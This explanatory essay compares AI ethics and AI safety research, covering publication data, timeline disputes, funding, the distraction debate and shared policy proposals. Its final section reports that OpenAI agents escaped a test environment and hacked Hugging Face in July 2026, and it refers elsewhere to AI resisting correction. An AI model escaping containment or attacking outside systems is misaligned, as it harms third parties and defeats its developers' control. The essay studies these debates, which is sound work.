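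To test the idea, Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. This is partly because the definitions assign most work on social bias to ethics, so Silva and Oduro also checked the vocabulary of papers in every category. Only 3 of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in safety terms. Papers showing that filters for toxic language penalise speakers of African American English presented this as an ethics problem, even though it is a side effect of making AI safer.

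Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not how severely. The figures also fit a more mundane explanation. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to any people or social groups, so the absence of Black communities is part of a much wider pattern. Someone trying to work out what a model's internal numbers represent has no reason to name any community. Silva and Oduro could fairly reply that a field which claims to protect humanity should find one. Agreeing on timelines would not settle this, because the two groups would still disagree about what "safety" should cover.

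### What counts as evidence?

AI ethics developed around documented harms. Its best-known studies measured how often face analysis software failed for darker-skinned women and showed that a health algorithm referred too few Black patients for care. The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe depends on a sequence of events that nobody has observed from start to finish: companies build AGI, it acquires harmful goals, it resists correction, and it defeats the people who try to stop it.

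Loi and colleagues call the probabilities that safety researchers attach to this story "false precision". We can estimate how often a coin lands heads by tossing it many times, but we can't run repeated trials of AGI. Surveys instead collect experts' personal judgements about something unprecedented, and calculations treat those judgements as if they were measurements. The surveys give this complaint some support, because their answers depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

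But leaving a risk out of one's plans is also a judgement about its probability. A regulator who spends nothing on AI catastrophe because no estimate of its probability is reliable acts just like one who is sure the probability is tiny. Loi and colleagues also make a multi-step argument, in which human rights violations erode democracy, weakened democracies can't coordinate, and humanity then fails to deal with existential threats. They call this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI, and suggest longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model. They may be right, but they acknowledge that showing longtermists have this bias would take empirical research, and nobody has observed this chain of events from start to finish either.

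Published research doesn't divide neatly into documented harm and speculation. Silva and Oduro also recorded what kinds of method and evidence each abstract mentioned, and a paper could count under several:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on models | 21.4% | 3.5% |
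| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Safety researchers at these conferences mostly run experiments on models that already exist. Only 28 of their 2,182 papers were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or keeping control of untrusted AI. They speculate when they extrapolate from today's models to much more capable ones, and they usually do this in a paper's motivation, not its results. Ethics papers used evidence from people, deployed systems and audits several times as often as safety papers, but most of them also used automated metrics. These figures cover only conference papers, and much writing about catastrophe appears on web forums and in company reports instead.

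Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists known for their scepticism about AI hype. In an autumn 2026 essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that governments badly underinvest in protection against catastrophes, including some that haven't happened yet. Their main example is pandemics. In 2019 a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year. Since the swine flu pandemic of 2009, at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations, most of which governments never carried out.

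Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to expected-value calculations about pandemics, but they strongly disagree with extending them to longtermism and AI-caused extinction. They ask for a well-grounded causal pathway, which a risk can have before it has killed anyone. By this standard, they take seriously Dario Amodei's warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet. They consider his wording somewhat hyperbolic but say the possibility deserves study, and they criticise security experts for neglecting it. Five years ago, Narayanan was already telling his Princeton students that cascading failures could take down most of the internet for a long time.

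Agreeing on 2035 would not necessarily end our two researchers' argument about evidence. An ethics researcher who doesn't count expert guesses about AGI as evidence can't accept a date based on them without giving up her objection. She disagrees about method more fundamentally than about dates, and she may have no timeline at all. If something else convinced her of the date, such as watching AI take over one profession after another, she could still ask for evidence about each later step. An incident in which AI resisted correction would persuade her more than a new forecast would. The sceptics in the 2023 debate likewise responded more strongly to imagined harm than to imagined speed.

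Two people who expect AGI at the same time can still disagree about how fast events will move once it is close. If capabilities improve gradually after 2035, small failures will provide evidence of the risks in time for people to act on it. But a safety researcher would worry that if AI rapidly improves itself, the first well-documented case of lost control might come too late for anyone to correct it.

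### A normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that AI is a normal technology, which spreads through society as electricity or computers did. *AI as Normal Technology*, their original essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is when a person or organisation decides to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which sometimes happens only after companies, laws and social norms have changed. They argue that diffusion is slow wherever mistakes are dangerous.

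People often take this thesis for a long timeline, but only part of it is about time:

| Claim | Is it about timing? | If both researchers expect AGI in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| AI spreads slowly in safety-critical areas | Yes, about its effects on society | They can still disagree about when AGI will change society |
| AI will be about as important as the industrial revolution | No, about size | They can still disagree about whether AI could go far beyond this |
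| AI amplifies risks that already exist | No, about causes | They still disagree |
| Alignment is the wrong remedy for problems such as AI-assisted pandemics | No, about remedies | They still disagree |

Most forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive, whereas the slow-diffusion claim is about the later date when it changes society. If AGI arrives in 2035 and hospitals, courts and power companies take another 20 years to rely on it, society changes in the 2050s. Two people can agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree by decades about when society will change. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI will "only" have as much impact as the industrial revolution, which meets the usual definition of transformative AI. If asked only whether transformative AI is coming, they would agree with many people in AI safety.

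Slow diffusion also protects against some dangers better than others. It would delay gradual disempowerment, because people can hand over a job or a decision only by adopting AI for it. It protects much less against an AI that acts without permission, which can harm people who never adopted it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents hacked other companies that had not decided to adopt them.

Narayanan and Kapoor would treat such a hack as an existing weakness that AI makes worse. The internet was fragile before capable agents existed, and by 2022 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, had already stopped covering severe state-backed cyberattacks. Someone with this view would repair the internet, prepare for pandemics and support slowly decaying institutions, such as newspapers that lose readers to chatbots. People who see AI itself as the source of the danger would instead try to give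 it safe goals or keep it under control.

The difference between AI as an amplifier of risk and AI as a source of risk doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, but it may depend on how capable AGI is. Better defences work well against an attacker whose abilities stay roughly constant. A safety researcher would object that an AI much more capable than its defenders could get around whatever they build, whether it arrived in 2035 or 2085. Researchers in the two groups could therefore agree about the date and still disagree about how far AI can surpass people.

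Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that the public has heard only two stories about recent warnings: either existential risk is real and imminent, or the people who warn of it are lying for commercial or political advantage. They offer a third, that the warnings are "sincere but simply wrong" and make AI safety harder to achieve. Their main example is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and claimed that AI could kill everyone by 2030 (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). A critic could think Coxon's warning points to the wrong remedies even if his date were 2060, so the dispute need not be about timelines, though the date can make it seem that way.

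### Who gains from talk of extinction?

Many critics in AI ethics think the warnings are not only wrong but also help AI companies escape responsibility. Gebru has made this charge for years. Google hired her in 2018 to assess bias in its products, and she left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA* reports her view that OpenAI uses impressive mathematical results to spread a false story about a superintelligence that doesn't exist, and that companies racing to sell shares to the public neglect ethics. In a CNN interview described in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she objected that talk of future autonomous machines draws attention away from discrimination and the concentration of corporate power. Whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another is a separate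 empirical question.

Other critics explain how the companies might benefit from the warnings. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender, one of Gebru's co-authors on the language model paper, calls the warnings part of a pattern of "unsubstantiated claims of power". Saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, and so worth investing in. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* adds that the warnings help companies to recruit staff and shape regulation. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* borrows the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink" for something that lets everyone pass on the blame until nobody is held responsible. Discussing what an AI might decide to do by itself draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do.

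Loi and colleagues offer a financial version of the argument. They argue that extinction won't threaten a company's profits if AI stays controllable, and that if AI becomes uncontrollable, nobody will be alive to collect them. In either case, the company can fund safety research without any near-term cost, whereas a duty to repair discrimination or environmental damage would cost it money immediately.

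The obvious reply is that these warnings do hurt companies in the near term. The Contrarian itself says that the 2026 alarm led more lawmakers to discuss regulation seriously, and prompted a bipartisan bill in Washington (since stalled) and new action by states and cities. Anthropic delayed training its next model. A company that tells the public its product could kill everyone gives customers a reason to leave and critics a quotation to use against it. Some of the best-known warnings also came from people who weren't selling AI. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* eight years before ChatGPT, and Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely.

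Critics have answers to some of this. A large company may prefer rules that a smaller rival couldn't afford to follow, and The Contrarian suspects that a slowdown might suit firms that want higher profits before a share sale. That could be true, but if critics read racing ahead as greed and slowing down as clever marketing, nothing a company does could count against their theory. A better test would be whether companies that warn about extinction also accept liability for the harms their products cause today, since the theory predicts that they won't.

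Even if companies benefit from fear of AI, that has no bearing on whether the danger is real. The Contrarian acknowledges that many people sincerely believe in the danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that the safety community coordinated its response to Coxon's resignation. They think the community was already anxious and eager for a newsworthy event that would let it be heard.

An ethics researcher who came to expect AGI in 2035 wouldn't trust AI companies more as a result. She might trust them less, because the same few firms would soon own machines that can do most cognitive work. Some safety researchers are closer to her view than their reputation suggests. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 wanted extra resources to go, above all, to preventing people from using AI to seize power. The two groups may still disagree about whether a lab that takes safety seriously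 is part of the solution, depending on whether they think the lab could be stopped. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 whatever anyone does has a reason to work inside the most careful company, but if the company could be stopped, there is a reason to stay outside and organise against it.

Loi and colleagues argue that AGI forecasts hide a choice that governments and citizens could make about what kinds of AI they want and who may build them. They use the term "technological determinism" for treating AGI as something that will happen whatever society decides. Their criticism doesn't apply to every forecast. The AI Futures Project, for example, states that its recent dates assume no government intervention. But the criticism is fair when people quote such a date without the assumption. When asked when AGI will arrive, a person could answer "never" because they expect voters to prevent it or because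 they think it is technically unachievable, so the answer alone doesn't show whether they are making a claim about technology.

### Separate conferences, funders and careers

Institutions could keep the two groups apart even if their beliefs converged. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure the separation by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used 216 keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list, so 1 means pure safety and 0 means pure ethics. They scored authors the same way, using all their papers.

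Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations among authors with at least two papers were between people in the same field. Safety and ethics authors were also harder to connect through chains of co-authors than chance would predict. Five steps were enough to link 16.9% of pairs with one author from each field, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were shuffled at random. Just 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, and Roytburg and Miller take this as a sign that contact depends on a few well-connected people.

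The divide is probably real, but these figures make it look deeper than it is. An author's label comes from the same papers that create the collaborations, so two people who always write together will always get the same label. Some of the 83.1% therefore results from the labelling method, and shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this. The few well-connected people also matter less than they seem to, because the top 1% of authors still lay on 52.9% of the paths when the labels were shuffled, and most co-authorship networks have hubs like these. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, all of whom publish regularly on these subjects, 51% had used keywords from both lists, so for about half of them the choice between safety and ethics isn't exclusive.

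The evidence on where the two fields publish is similarly mixed. Silva and Oduro found that 97% of safety papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language, and only 63 at the three conferences devoted to ethics. But two-thirds of ethics papers also appeared at the general conferences, so ethics researchers regularly present their work where safety researchers can see it.

Co-authorship shows who works together but not how people come to join one group. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: community building through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, publishing safety research, and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary student who joins a university group,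 reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at a technology company. She then realises that the community that shaped major decisions in her life also increasingly influences how companies, universities, the media and policymakers think about AI.

The study is qualitative and deliberately excludes AI ethics, so it can't show that the AI safety community is more closed than the AI ethics community. Its most important point about timelines is that forecasting is one of the safety community's own activities. A student may therefore come to expect AGI soon because she joined the community, rather than joining because she already expected it.

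The two groups also learned to argue in different places. AI ethics draws on the social sciences, critical theory and research on algorithmic fairness, mostly in universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, people who worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia, and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that safety researchers have gone to ethics conferences and bluntly asked people why they dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI. Such blunt questions may be a normal way to show interest on a safety forum, but at the conferences they felt like an interrogation and caused distrust.

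The two groups don't share a definition of AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of it as any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That would make someone who audits a court's risk scores a safety researcher. They find this definition appealing, but show that it conflicts with how people and organisations in AI safety think and talk about their field. The definition matters in practice when a funder uses it to decide who may apply, or a conference uses it to decide who reviews a paper.

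Training and careers could keep the two groups apart even if timelines had caused the whole split. Suppose that ten years ago two students differed only in when they expected AGI, so one trained in auditing and the other in the inner workings of language models. Each learned from supervisors who had made the same choice, published where reviewers valued those methods and won grants from funders who already knew the work. Now the auditor changes her mind and expects AGI in five years. In the court example, the catastrophe project was worth about ten audits when AGI was five years away. But if her lack of training makes her only a tenth as productive at that project as an experienced safety researcher, she would do about as much good with either project and may reasonably stay in auditing. She will then train new auditors, some of whom never had a view about AGI.

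Funding can have the same effect. A foundation that adopted AI safety because it expected AGI soon will have hired staff who know the field and supported organisations that now depend on it. If it comes to expect AGI later, those staff and organisations will still be there, with good reasons to keep going. The budget could stay much as it was even if nobody still believed in the shorter timeline that explained the original decision. 80,000 Hours has said that it would have a fairly high threshold for changing course.

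Nobody has yet shown that institutions preserve the split in this way. Roytburg and Miller combined six years of papers into one network, so their analysis can't show whether the gap is closing. Their data would allow a better test, because many researchers' timelines shortened sharply between 2022 and 2023. If beliefs about timelines were keeping the groups apart, AI ethics researchers whose timelines shortened should have started writing papers with safety researchers in the years that followed. If they kept the same co-authors, that would point to institutions, or to disagreements about morals and evidence that agreeing on timelines wouldn't settle.

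## Do work on present harms and work on future catastrophe have to compete?

A researcher with one year available can audit a court's software or work on preventing a future catastrophe, and which is worth more can depend on her AI timeline. A society can do both, unless they draw on the same limited supply of money, skilled people, lawmakers' time or public attention. If they do, shorter timelines will tend to draw resources away from work on present harms, and the people doing that work have good reason to object. Otherwise, researchers with very different timelines can each do their own work, and may even support the same policies.

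### Does talk of catastrophe take attention from present-day harms?

In June 2023, soon after leading AI researchers and company heads signed a statement on extinction risk, *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, disputes this advice. In Noema that summer, Blake Richards and three co-authors named problems that regulators, researchers and the public might neglect, including mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse of AI.

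The complaint was still current in November 2026, when Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Axios that existential risk was "stealing all the attention" (Mills (2026), in *Wharton's Mollick*). Mollick thinks people obviously should worry about the apocalypse, but he also wants them to discuss how to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and how a technology that is damaging schools could become a universal tutor. Unlike some critics in AI ethics, he doesn't accuse anyone of distracting the public on purpose. His complaint also doesn't depend on a long timeline, because a debate about extinction could crowd out a debate about jobs even if AGI were five years away.

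*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of the argument into two steps. Talk of extinction must increase hype and investment, and that increase must then reduce effort on present-day harms. Either step could fail. For example, ChatGPT may have caused the investment, which may then have caused the talk of extinction.

It also matters whether critics mean that work on present-day harms gets a smaller share of effort or a smaller amount. In an invented example, funders spend $100 million a year on the risks of AI, $80 million of it on present-day harms. If alarm about extinction brings in another $60 million, and the share for present-day harms falls from 80% to 55%, work on those harms gets $88 million, which is more than before. A count of newspaper articles or grants about extinction therefore cannot establish that work on present-day harms lost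 funding.

### What happens when people read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on individuals. They recruited 10,800 people online for three experiments in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short opening texts that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the style would be the same across groups.

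Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each of several possible effects, how likely the effect was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened. The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed these ratings. The p-value is the chance of a change at least that large if the headlines made no difference, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

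| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
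| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about catastrophe made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, and mostly left their worries about immediate harms unchanged or slightly increased them. The exception was a fall of 0.42 points for impact in May, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not recur in June. The average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which could be due to chance. In June, people in every group thought that immediate harms were more likely than existential catastrophe and that AI was more capable of causing them.

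This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry about AI. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong forum post, goes further and treats the experiments as showing that the distraction claim is false. But a participant can rate every harm highly, whereas a minister with one bill to introduce has to leave something out. Reading five headlines once is also very different from living through months of news coverage, and Mollick was complaining about late 2026, after far more alarm than there had been in early 2024. Hoes was more careful than the title of the article, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems (University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*).

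Campaigners may win more public support by talking about AI's present-day harms than by warning of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, safety campaigners who want public support for regulation have reason to talk about these harms too.

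### Budgets, hiring and lawmakers' time

Searches and donations from 2023 also give little sign that concern about existential risk distracts from present harms. In one analysis of Google searches from January 2022 onwards, a one-standard-deviation rise in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.4 in searches for the linguist Emily Bender and 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3, and most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Several prominent critics also gained Twitter followers faster than before.

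However, the analysis assumes that only general interest in AI affected both kinds of search. That is doubtful, because a news story in which Bender dismisses talk of extinction could lead readers to look up both her and extinction. Her growing fame might also reflect interest in the quarrel more than in the harms she writes about.

Grants are closer to what critics worry about. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 (about $114,000 a year) and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023 (about $443,000 a year). Its grants to DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year between the same dates. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present-day harms. So the extinction warnings of spring 2023 did not cause an immediate collapse in funding. But foundations take months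 to decide on grants, and we can't tell whether these would have been larger without the warnings.

The changes at Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours are clearer examples of competition, because each had limited staff and chose to give AI risk more of their time. But both organisations compare very different causes, so most of the time and money they moved to AI safety would probably have gone elsewhere, perhaps to global health or pandemics, rather than to present harms such as biased software.

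Governments' time is also limited, but in 2023 they spent it on both kinds of harm. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, and members of Congress introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights and deepfakes. At the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November, three of the four discussions about risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to present-day harms. Because the summit's agenda was limited, this focus left less time for present-day harms. But the summit might not have happened without concern about catastrophe, in which case the focus took no time away from present-day harms.

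None of this evidence measures what happens inside institutions. In September 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, still listed funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. Researchers could answer them by following the same funders, university departments and legislative committees from before 2023 to the present, and recording the amount and share of their effort that went to each kind of risk. Comparing institutions that took up the argument about extinction with similar ones that ignored it would also help. The experiments are evidence against the idea that individuals are distracted from present harms, but until someone does this research, claims about budgets and laws remain mostly guesses.

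### Supporting the same policy for different reasons

Even where resources are limited, some work may be useful to both groups. In *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas propose that the two groups cooperate through what lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement". People make such an agreement when they support the same practical measure but can't agree on the reasons for it, and the matter is too urgent to wait until they do. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a well-known example.

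Limits on AI that manipulates people or secretly watches them could attract this kind of support. Someone concerned with present-day harms may want them because companies already use personal data to influence what people do, while someone concerned with the far future may fear that a government could use such tools to make its values permanent. Stix and Maas also suggest rules for military AI, measures against disinformation, and norms for publishing research that others could misuse. They favour policies that don't assume AI will improve but would still work if it did, so a legislator could vote for one without having a view on timelines.

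They argue from history that divided experts lose influence. In 2003 a public dispute between the nanotechnologists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced their field to a caricature. By contrast, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. These are two of three selected cases, too small a sample to show how often unity works. The scientists who opposed missile defences also agreed on why the defences were dangerous, so their success is weak evidence about groups that disagree on the reasons.

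Stix and Maas acknowledge three weaknesses in their proposal. An agreement may break down when AI changes, because nobody has worked out where it stops applying. It may also end a discussion that would have led both groups to a better policy. And if the wording is vague, the two groups may agree only that developers should be "responsible", which doesn't commit anyone to anything.

Independent audits are a good test of how far such an agreement can go. In TIME, supporters point out that audits have already revealed bias in facial recognition and could also catch AI that subverts human control. Both groups could therefore support a law that gives auditors access to companies' systems, whatever their beliefs about timelines. But the auditors would still have to decide what to look for. Testing whether software treats defendants fairly takes different skills from testing whether an AI system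 can escape its developer's control, so an agency with ten auditors would have to divide them between the two. Beliefs about timelines would affect that decision.

### Could ordinary risk analysis divide the effort?

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest handling AI risks the way many companies handle several risks at once. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and prepare for a time when its whole business may no longer be viable. Its managers would normally estimate the likelihood and impact of each risk, place both on a grid, and respond to each in proportion, rather than treat the two as rival beliefs.

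Sætra and Danaher tentatively rate human extinction from runaway AI as low likelihood and very high impact, and bias and discrimination as extremely high likelihood but lower impact. The four standard responses to a risk are to tolerate it, treat it by making changes, transfer it to someone else, or terminate the activity that causes it. A government could therefore acknowledge that AI might cause extinction and still tolerate that risk for now, or it could treat both risks at the same time.

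A grid like this needs a time limit. Asha and Ben, the two invented forecasters, agree about how dangerous AGI is, but Ben would rate catastrophe as more likely on a grid that ran to 2030, and Asha on one that ran to 2060. If the grid had no date, they could argue about where extinction belongs without noticing that they were thinking of different years.

The idea of a proportionate response also leaves open the hardest question, which is how to divide money between present harms and future catastrophe. If officials multiply likelihood by impact and count all future people, preventing extinction could take nearly the whole budget even if extinction is very unlikely. Officials who reject such calculations, as AlgorithmWatch does when basic rights are at stake, need another rule.

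Sætra and Danaher expect some critics to reject the method. Critics who see talk of extinction as a way for powerful people to protect their position think that putting extinction on the grid already concedes too much. Bender, for instance, has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Sætra and Danaher's best suggestion for such cases is to separate the size of a risk from the political effects of discussing it, so that people at least know which they are arguing about. This could make the debate clearer, but it won't persuade anyone who objects mainly to the political effects.

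### When present-day harms could lead to catastrophe

The two kinds of work would compete much less if reducing present-day harms also reduced the risk of catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) made an early case that the harms of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. Kasirzadeh (2024) gives a fuller account in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She contrasts "decisive" risk, the usual story in which a very capable AI suddenly causes disaster, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms wear down society's ability to recover until an event it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

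Her main example is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, automation has removed almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and household devices have become easy to hack. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. None of this requires any single AI system to be superintelligent or to want to harm anyone.

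Work that keeps society healthy could matter whatever the date of AGI, because it would start to reduce the risk of permanent collapse immediately. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a severe shock has a 2% chance of happening each year. If a healthy society has a 1% chance of never recovering from each shock, its chance of permanent collapse over 30 years is about 0.6%. If a weakened society has a 10% chance of never recovering, the figure is about 5.8%, and neither figure depends on when AGI arrives.

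Kasirzadeh's scenario differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because the economy and the state no longer need them. In her scenario, people may still be needed, but their institutions have become too fragile to survive a shock. She also describes how present-day harms could have permanent effects, which Prunkl and Whittlestone's discussion of lasting injustice did not.

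The weakest step in Kasirzadeh's argument is from collapse to permanent collapse. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, pointing to how COVID-19 disrupted economies and daily life everywhere. The pandemic does show that a local crisis can quickly become global, but societies recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that they would not recover from the next crisis. She recommends simulations and monitoring to find out when accumulated harms become dangerous, and acknowledges that these still need a lot of development.

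Her argument also doesn't cover every present-day harm. She notes that not all of them have existential implications, and she builds her scenario from those that could weaken whole systems. Mass surveillance and fake news fit it well. A biased risk score in a county court fits less well, unless many such injustices together destroy trust in the law. Anyone who works on biased risk scores because they are unfair to defendants doesn't need her argument and may not want to rely on it, since the unfairness would matter just as much if biased courts had no effect on the risk of collapse.

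### What people with very different timelines agreed on

In 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which researchers with sharply opposed expectations tried to find out how much they agreed on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread gradually. Nicholas Carlini, also a co-author, wrote the first draft.

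They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, but expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

Even so, they agreed on eleven points. Several were predictions, such as that AI would probably soon match experts on most existing tests and yet might still fail at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029. Others concerned what to do:

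- Fund research on alignment, but don't rely on it as the only defence.
- Keep current AI from controlling critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decisions.
- Require companies to be open about their safety measures, with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers.
- Give governments enough expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.
- Watch for companies secretly using AI to make rapid improvements to AI.

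This is strong evidence that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on when strong AGI will arrive. Someone who expects it in 2030 and someone who expects nothing like it for half a century would both see value in a government adopting the whole list.

Narayanan and Kapoor also agreed with the other side that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, the normal-technology view would have failed or stopped being useful. Their disagreement therefore depends on dates much more than the 2023 disagreement between superforecasters and AI safety researchers, who remained far apart even when they assumed very rapid economic growth. But Narayanan and Kapoor can't easily change the date and keep their other beliefs. They expect strong AGI to take a long time because they think AI has to learn from the real world, which limits how fast it can improve.

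Several disagreements were still tied to these expectations:

| Issue | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| AI that improves AI | It will probably bring rapid progress | Limits outside the laboratory will slow it down |
| High scores on tests | Some are important evidence that AI will soon automate AI research | They are a poor guide to whether AI can do the job |
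| Alignment | It is essential for strong AGI, because other controls will probably fail | It is helpful, alongside other ways to control AI |
| Handing important decisions to AI | It may make sense later, if AI is shown to be safe | People will still have the work of controlling AI and deciding how to use it |

The disagreement about alignment matters most when dividing funding. Both sides would fund alignment research, but someone who expects every other control to fail within ten years would give it a much larger share. Agreement was easier for the six because the essay doesn't divide a budget, so they did not have to settle how much alignment research was worth compared with, say, better defences against hackers.

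The essay also shows more about whether people with different timelines can agree than about whether AI ethics and AI safety researchers can. Narayanan and Kapoor are critics of AI hype who accept that governments should prepare for some disasters that have never happened. None of the eleven points deals with discrimination, privacy or the exploitation of workers, and one is that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. A researcher who has spent years documenting how employers use AI to monitor their staff might reject that last point. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, includes a section on why it is hard to find a middle ground with *AI 2027*, so finding agreement took some effort even between these two relatively close views.

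### One intrusion, two explanations

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that they were its own (Fortune (2026)). In *A big week for AI denialism*, Newton describes it as the first publicly known case of AI agents planning and carrying out such an attack by themselves.

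Many people in AI safety saw the attack as the kind of event they had been predicting. Fortune called it a warning shot and noted that safety researchers had warned of such incidents for years. According to Newton, safety experts also told the public that OpenAI's models had apparently reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's own safety plan. On this view, the attack is early evidence that people may lose control of more capable systems.

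Critics of OpenAI saw the attack as a familiar problem, a present-day harm with an identifiable victim and a company that should answer for it. One person quoted in Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* objected that saying a model "went rogue" blames the model instead of OpenAI. The company had built the agents, chosen the test and failed to contain them. It reportedly did not know about the attack until Hugging Face announced it (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*).

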